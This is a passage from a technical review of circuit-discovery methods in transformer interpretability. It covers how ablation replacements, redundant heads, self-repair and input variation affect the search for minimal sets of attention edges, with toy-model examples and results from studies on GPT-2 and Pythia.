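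Saparov and colleagues therefore tested every weight twice. In the last layer, they first set each weight in the final token's row to zero and recomputed the score of the model's original answer. Then they set the weight to the largest in the row and rescaled. If either change lowered the score by more than 0.4, they marked the edge as important. In earlier layers, they also marked an edge if changing it noticeably altered the attention weight of an important edge in the last layer.

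In the second test, raising one weight also shrinks the others. In the row (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), raising the second weight to 0.90 and rescaling gives (0.49, 0.49, 0.03). The first token loses almost half its weight, so the answer may suffer even if the model never used the second token. For this kind of reason, Saparov and colleagues kept a marked edge only if they could identify which features of the input caused it and trace a path from it to the output. In trained models, the remaining edges mostly fitted one algorithm, in which each point in the graph collects the set of points reachable from it and each layer merges these sets. They didn't find this algorithm when they ran the same analysis on an untrained model.

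A minimal edge set can't record an edge like this well. A zero-based search would keep the four strong edges and drop the weak one, even though the weak one identifies the token that matters.

### Which conclusions survive a change of replacement

The proof behind optimal ablation shows that if a model fails even with the best possible constants, it also fails with zeros, averages and values from random inputs. The proof doesn't cover masking, because masking also changes the other weights in the row. In the 20-edge model, no pair of constants for L2(4,2) and L2(4,3) gives more than 50% accuracy, so at least one of those weights has to vary with the input, whatever replaces the other. But the claim that the model needs L2(4,2) in particular doesn't hold.

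For other cases, the evidence comes from studies that repeated an experiment with a second replacement. They removed heads or larger components, so they are only a rough guide to single attention edges. Large effects of removal mostly held up:

- *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. Removing a few heads with zeros, averages or values chosen for each prompt had the same result. The models never gave the shifted answer and always gave the ordinary one.
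- *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranks the parts of GPT-2 Small by their role in recalling facts. The first feed-forward block came top with both zeros and averages, although the effects were smaller with averages.
- Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that removing the heads and feed-forward blocks identified for one task damaged other tasks about as much. They used zeros, repeated the work with averages and reached the same conclusions.

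Keep-only tests depend more on the replacement, which makes sense because they replace nearly everything at once. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) switches the replacement from averages to zeros in two Llama models. Removing the selected heads still did the most damage. But in the larger model, a comparison group that did far less damage when removed also scored well when it was the only group kept. The paper suggests that redundancy may explain this, or that zeroing the other heads removed interference.

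*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) adds a useful check for any keep-only test, which is whether keeping more components helps. If the share of unchanged predictions stays flat as more components are kept, the test can't distinguish a good set from a bad one. In Oskin's main model, that share rose by 63 percentage points between keeping no components and keeping 2,048.

Small differences between circuits are the most likely to change with the choice of replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits work slightly better on the group of inputs they came from than on other groups. They did, by a statistically significant margin, in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs. The advantage was not significant in any model when the replacements were averages. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the original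 advantage to the replacement values rather than to real specialisation.

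## Do redundancy and compensation leave one minimal set to find?

Backward elimination found the same three edges in the 20-edge model, whatever order it tested the edges in. Adding a duplicate of the layer 2 head changes this result.

The larger model has 30 edges, ten per head. It adds up the attention each token receives in the two layer 2 heads and outputs the token with the highest total. L2H1(4,2) is the edge through which position 4 reads position 2 in the first of these heads, and L2H2(4,2) is its copy in the second. The table gives the totals for B and C after various cuts, with plain zeroing and recomputed attention.

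| Edges removed | B / C on A B C A | B / C on A B C B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 1.96 | 100% |
| L2(4,2) in one head | 0.80 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 1.96 | 100% |
| L2(4,2) in both heads | 0 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 1.96 | 50% |
| L2(4,3) in one head | 1.60 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 100% |
| L1(3,2) | 1.60 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 1.09 | 100% |
| L1(3,2), and L2(4,3) in one head | 1.60 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.55 | 50% |

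By the single-removal test, the task needs only L1(2,1), which both heads depend on. But if a researcher kept only that edge, position 4 would receive nothing.

Backward elimination avoids this mistake by keeping one copy of each duplicated edge, and which copy it keeps depends on the order of the tests. If the search works back from the output and starts with head 1, it removes all of head 1's edges and ends with L1(2,1), L2H2(4,2) and L2H2(4,3). If it starts with head 2, it keeps head 1's copies instead. Other orders keep one edge from each head. There are four minimal sets, each with three edges and 100% accuracy. In the intact model each head fetches both B and C, although the two mixed sets make it look as if one head fetches B and the other fetches C.

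The last row of the table is less obvious. Without L1(3,2), B gets 0.73 on A B C B because it occurs twice, and C exceeds that only if both copies of L2(4,3) are present. A search that removes one of those copies early must therefore keep L1(3,2), and it can finish its pass with four edges. A second pass would drop L1(3,2), because by then most of the edges that brought B to position 4 are gone.

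So sufficiency is no longer monotonic. L1(2,1), L2H1(4,2) and L2H1(4,3) are enough by themselves, but if the researcher also restores position 4's edge to itself in both heads, the model wrongly answers B on the input A B C B. The blocking-set method then gives the wrong bound. Apart from pairs that include L1(2,1), there are four pairs of edges that break the model when the researcher removes both edges. The smallest set that contains L1(2,1) and at least one edge from each of these pairs has four edges, although three are enough for the model to work.

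### Minimal sets of different sizes

Minimal sets can also differ in size, as with the digit that reaches position 4 either over one direct edge or over two. In the exclusive-or network that Hadad and colleagues use, the components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1\oplus x_2$, $x_1\oplus x_2$ and 0. Eight sets of these components produce the right answer, $x_2$, but fail if any single component is removed. One set has one component, four have two, two have three and one has five.

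Removing either copy of $x_1$ from a set that contains $x_2$ and both copies breaks the set, but removing both leaves $x_2$, which is correct. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal, and they reserve "subset-minimal" for sets that contain no smaller working set. The pair $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$ is subset-minimal because neither component works alone, yet it is twice as large as it needs to be. Further cutting can't take a search from this pair to the best solution, $x_2$ alone, because $x_2$ isn't one of the pair's components.

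### Cutting pairs and groups

Cutting every pair of edges in the 30-edge model takes 435 tests and exposes both duplicated edges. If the model had a third identical head, cutting pairs would miss the duplicated edges. The researcher would have to cut triples instead, and that model's 40 edges form 9,880 triples.

Cutting the same query-key pair in every head of a layer at once takes far fewer tests, only 20 for the two-head model. One of these tests, cutting L2(4,2) in both heads, lowers accuracy to 50%. This method works when the duplicates read from the same position in the same layer, but it misses a second path that runs through another position or layer.

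Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set S of parts that the researcher already knows to be important. They measure the effect of removing each other part u twice, once from the intact model and once with S already gone, and rank the parts by how much the effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal{E}(u\mid\text{intact})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. For the two-head model, we can use the loss of accuracy instead. If S is L2H1(4,2), the growth is 50 percentage points for L2H2(4,2) and zero for every other edge. The growth is zero for L1(2,1) because that edge was just as important before.

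In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, three of them in S, the method takes 284 evaluations. Testing every group of three heads would take 487,344. This reduction depends on knowing S, so the method extends a known set.

### Later parts that respond to a cut

In the two-head model, the surviving copy does exactly what it did before the cut. In larger models, later parts can also change what they do when an earlier part is removed, which researchers call self-repair.

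In the best-known case, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

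In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named a similar compensation the Hydra effect, after finding it between the layers of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured it head by head in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with the drop in that score when they replaced the head's output with one from another input. If a head contributes 2.0 and the score falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have repaired 1.5. They averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, to measure the head's actual role and not noise. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and removing them still left a small, noticeable loss.

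Some compensation happens without backup components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) credits Rushing and Nanda with tracing part of the effect to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer. Suppose the stream consists of two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4, for a total length of 5. After the stream is scaled to length 1, the second part has length 0.8. If a cut removes the first part, the second grows to 1.0, although no component has changed its behaviour. Masking entries in a row of attention weights has much the same effect on the entries that remain.

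Another part of the repair comes from GPT-2 Small's "negative" heads, which work differently from the backup heads. They normally lower the score of the correct name after earlier heads have promoted it, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two negative heads, in layers 10 and 11.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* goes further, arguing that the opposition already exists in the undamaged model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the correct score and a second subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first head lowers the total to 0. The loss is 2, although the head directly contributed 3, because the second head no longer subtracts 1. This can look like repair, but nothing has taken over the first head's job. In the name task, all seven heads that the paper could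 reach and that followed its formula were counterweights like the second head.

#### Telling repair from duplication

A researcher can separate self-repair from duplication by freezing the later parts at the outputs they had in the intact model. In the two-head model, freezing head 2 before cutting L2H1(4,2) makes no difference, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the heads their method had selected, the correct name's lead fell sharply, so the repair depended on those heads changing their outputs.

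Removing the three name movers leaves the correct name with almost 90% of its lead. A search that tries removing those heads first and tolerates a loss of just over 10% could discard them and keep the backups. The resulting set would pass the keep-only test but describe the intact model poorly, because that model relies mainly on the name movers.

Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model doesn't solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to a useless head in every measurement of that kind. They also measured how often a ranking places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 50%. The best ranking from the intact model scored 66.5%, and their own scored 94.1%. That figure dropped to about 40% when S was instead a set of three unrelated heads whose removal did similar damage. So the backups respond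 specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

### When the same ablation helps and hurts

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found a case in the same GPT-2 task where even the sign of an effect depends on how far the change can spread. They removed small signals rather than attention weights. Earlier heads write these signals into the residual stream, and a later head uses them to determine where it attends.

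They removed the signal in two ways. A global ablation removes it from the earlier head's output, which may affect every later component. A local ablation removes it only from the input of one later head. For most heads, both lowered the correct name's lead. For the name mover (9,6), in layer 9, the global ablation lowered the lead and the local one raised it. The local ablation reduced this head's attention, as they expected, and the model did better the more that attention fell.

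Franco and Crovella do not settle the cause. In the local test, all later effects must follow from the change in (9,6). Either its normal output does some harm on these prompts, or later components respond so strongly to its loss that they more than make up for it. In the global test, other heads lose the signal too, and their losses seem to outweigh the gain. A search based on local tests could therefore remove this connection as harmful, while one based on global tests could keep it.

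A local ablation typically changed the vector's length by less than 1%, so unfamiliar inputs are a less likely explanation here than when a whole head is removed.

### Functions spread over many heads

Redundancy also arises when several heads each supply part of the signal. Suppose ten heads each contribute 0.1 to the right answer's score, and the best wrong answer scores 0.55. Any six heads are enough, so there are 210 minimal sets. Removing up to four heads doesn't change the model's answer, so the single-removal test counts all ten as unnecessary, even though the task needs six of them.

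*Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, gives evidence that real attention is often spread out like this. They trained a substitute for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The substitute breaks the layer's work into 100,000 features, each with its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also became harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

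The spreading also appears to cross layers. Breaking down the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 into features jointly took about half as many active features as breaking them down separately, for the same error. These 2025 results were presented as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting, and they come from a much larger model than those in most edge-ablation studies. If the results hold up, one head's edge is sometimes the wrong unit to search for, because it carries only parts of several functions.

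Computation can be spread out in small models too. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small transformer that looks up one bit at a given address in a memory. With a small memory, its attention maps showed the look-up plainly. With a larger one, attention from the final position was barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Flipping the bit in that cell still changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model was still reading the right cell.

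#### Many heads know the answer, but the model needs most of them

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues found in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* (2025) that duplicated information doesn't always produce a small sufficient set. Their one-layer transformer has 16 heads. It outputs 4 if a sequence contains more 1s than 0s, ignoring any 2s, and 5 otherwise, followed by an end marker.

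They first trained a new linear classifier on each head's output, and it exceeded 98% accuracy for about half of the heads. These heads attend about equally to 0s and 1s and hardly at all to 2s. Then, for each head, they zeroed all the others and measured accuracy with the model's own output layer. All but one head scored 50%, no better than guessing. Only two pairs of heads exceeded 80%, and high accuracy required most of the 16 heads.

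The reason is that many heads push towards 4 or towards 5 whatever the input. For example, one head might add 5 points to the answer 4 plus a small signal from the count, while another adds 5 points to the answer 5 plus a similar signal. With both heads present, the constants cancel and the answer depends on the count, but with only one, the model always gives that head's answer. Zsámboki and colleagues found that the model uses these constants for its other job, writing the end marker after the answer.

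A keep-only search that zeroes the removed heads would therefore retain most of the heads, even though about half of them individually contain enough information. Replacing the removed heads with their average outputs would preserve the balance, and the same search might then keep far fewer.

### Different inputs need different edges

Even without duplication, the minimal set depends on which inputs are tested. In the original 20-edge model, L2(4,2) alone is sufficient for A B C A, because B is the only token that reaches the output. L2(4,3) alone is sufficient for A B C B. Together, these two edges still aren't sufficient for the whole task without L1(2,1), which neither input requires when tested alone.

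Larger models show this kind of variation with ordinary prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Franco et al., 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the GPT-2 name task and found that the circuits fell into families that matched the prompts' wording. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples in a search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

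*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with more control by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the tokens are. In the copying task, a prompt contains five tokens, a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and the model must output the target. Four groups of prompts used tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and a fifth, mixed group served as a control. The study ran ACDC three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

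Circuits from the same token-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, so frequency influenced which edges the search kept. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were also bigger. In Pythia-410M, they contained 4.9% of all edges, compared with 4.1% for the most common tokens. A natural interpretation is that the model copies rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

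Further tests suggest that the edges that seemed specific to one group are substitutes for others that have the same function. When the study added the edges found for only one group to those shared by all five, Pythia-1.4B's accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on that group's own prompts and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by about one point. Edges that occurred in at least three of the five groups also closed almost the whole gap in every model but the smallest.

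In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs of the search within a single band. But across the five models, each circuit scored almost exactly as well on another run's test prompts as on those from its own run. The paper concludes that the search samples from a class of interchangeable circuits. The edges in these circuits connect components and apply to all token positions together, so the result doesn't rule out differences between individual attention edges. Still, 75% to 93% of the band-specific edges involved attention.

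A researcher who wants a stable set can repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points. However, the resulting set can still vary if the duplicates are exact. In the two-head model, a search with a random order would keep each copy of L2(4,2) about half the time, so a majority vote over three runs could contain either one.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

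Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether only one explanation meets the standards researchers use to judge explanations. If so, the explanation is identifiable. They trained feed-forward networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

They found several explanations at each stage:

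- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without a single error.
- A single circuit allowed several interpretations of what its parts compute.
- Several algorithms passed a perfect patching test, in which swapping internal values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted.
- Even for one algorithm, its variables could be located in more than one part of the network's internal space.

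*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with the size of the network. A bigger model alone therefore doesn't narrow the choice, but a different kind of test might. In the two-head model, all four minimal sets perform the task perfectly, but only the intact attention pattern shows that each head reads both positions.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that real models, like toy networks, can have more than one sufficient group of neurons. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In the same study, zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

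The problem here is that a single trained model has several minimal sets. Differences between training runs are a separate problem, and they were large in Muşat's look-up models and small in Darade and Thorat's digit models.

### Enough in combination with what?

Chang and Bergen (2025) make a different objection in *Bigram Subnetworks*. Removing a circuit from a full model can show that the circuit is necessary for a behaviour, but not that it is sufficient, because it may depend on other parts of the model. They therefore want to see what a circuit does when only a small, well-understood base is left to support it.

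The usual base is an empty circuit. A keep-only test on attention edges starts close to that, but it leaves the embeddings, the feed-forward networks and the output layer in place, so "sufficient" means sufficient together with those parts. Chang and Bergen propose starting with the part of a model that makes bigram predictions, which are predictions of the next token from the current one alone. This base is convenient for studying attention because bigram predictions don't require any edge from one position to another.

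They searched for such a part by learning a mask over individual weights and setting all the others to zero. About 10 million weights were enough in every model, regardless of size. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave predictions that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. Most of the selected weights were in feed-forward networks, especially the first. Removing them from the full model badly damaged its predictions, so the part passed both kinds of test. An experimenter could add a candidate set of attention edges to this base and see whether the copying or look-up appears.

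In one check, they also found weights that imitated bigram predictions in models with random, untrained weights, particularly when they supplied the embeddings of a trained model. The match was worse than after training, but a search over many millions of weights can still produce some of the desired behaviour from weights that training never shaped. Running the same search on an untrained model shows how much of the result could come from the search alone.

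### Checking a search on a known mechanism

Researchers can check an edge search on a model whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr compiles short, readable programs into the weights of transformers that run them. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, so that their weights are closer to those of ordinary models. With either, a researcher can run an edge search without looking at the built-in circuit, then count the edges the search missed and the ones it added by mistake. The researcher can also use the same known circuit to compare replacements, thresholds and search orders.

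In the hand-made examples, backward elimination found only three of the four edges that the 20-edge model uses, and three of the six that the two-head version uses. The three edges it returned for the two-head version still pass the keep-only test. A benchmark should therefore report both how many of the built-in edges a search recovers and whether the edges it returns pass the keep-only test, since a search for a small sufficient set and a search for every edge the model uses have different correct answers.

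Built-in mechanisms are also cleaner than learned ones, since a compiled program has duplicate paths only if someone writes them in. Success on such a program is therefore weak evidence that a search can handle the backups in GPT-2. But a researcher can add an exact copy of one head, as in the two-head model, and check whether the search reports that either copy is enough. Adding a head that becomes active only when another fails would similarly test how the search handles self-repair.

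As a check that falls between built-in and natural mechanisms, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying a token from the prompt and one for ignoring the prompt and answering from memory. Direct ablations in six models, done before the circuit search, confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The search then found different edges for the two rules, and follow-up tests found that the circuits also functioned differently. The same tests had found no reliable difference between rare and common tokens. Since they did find one here, that earlier result is unlikely to mean that they can't detect separate mechanisms.
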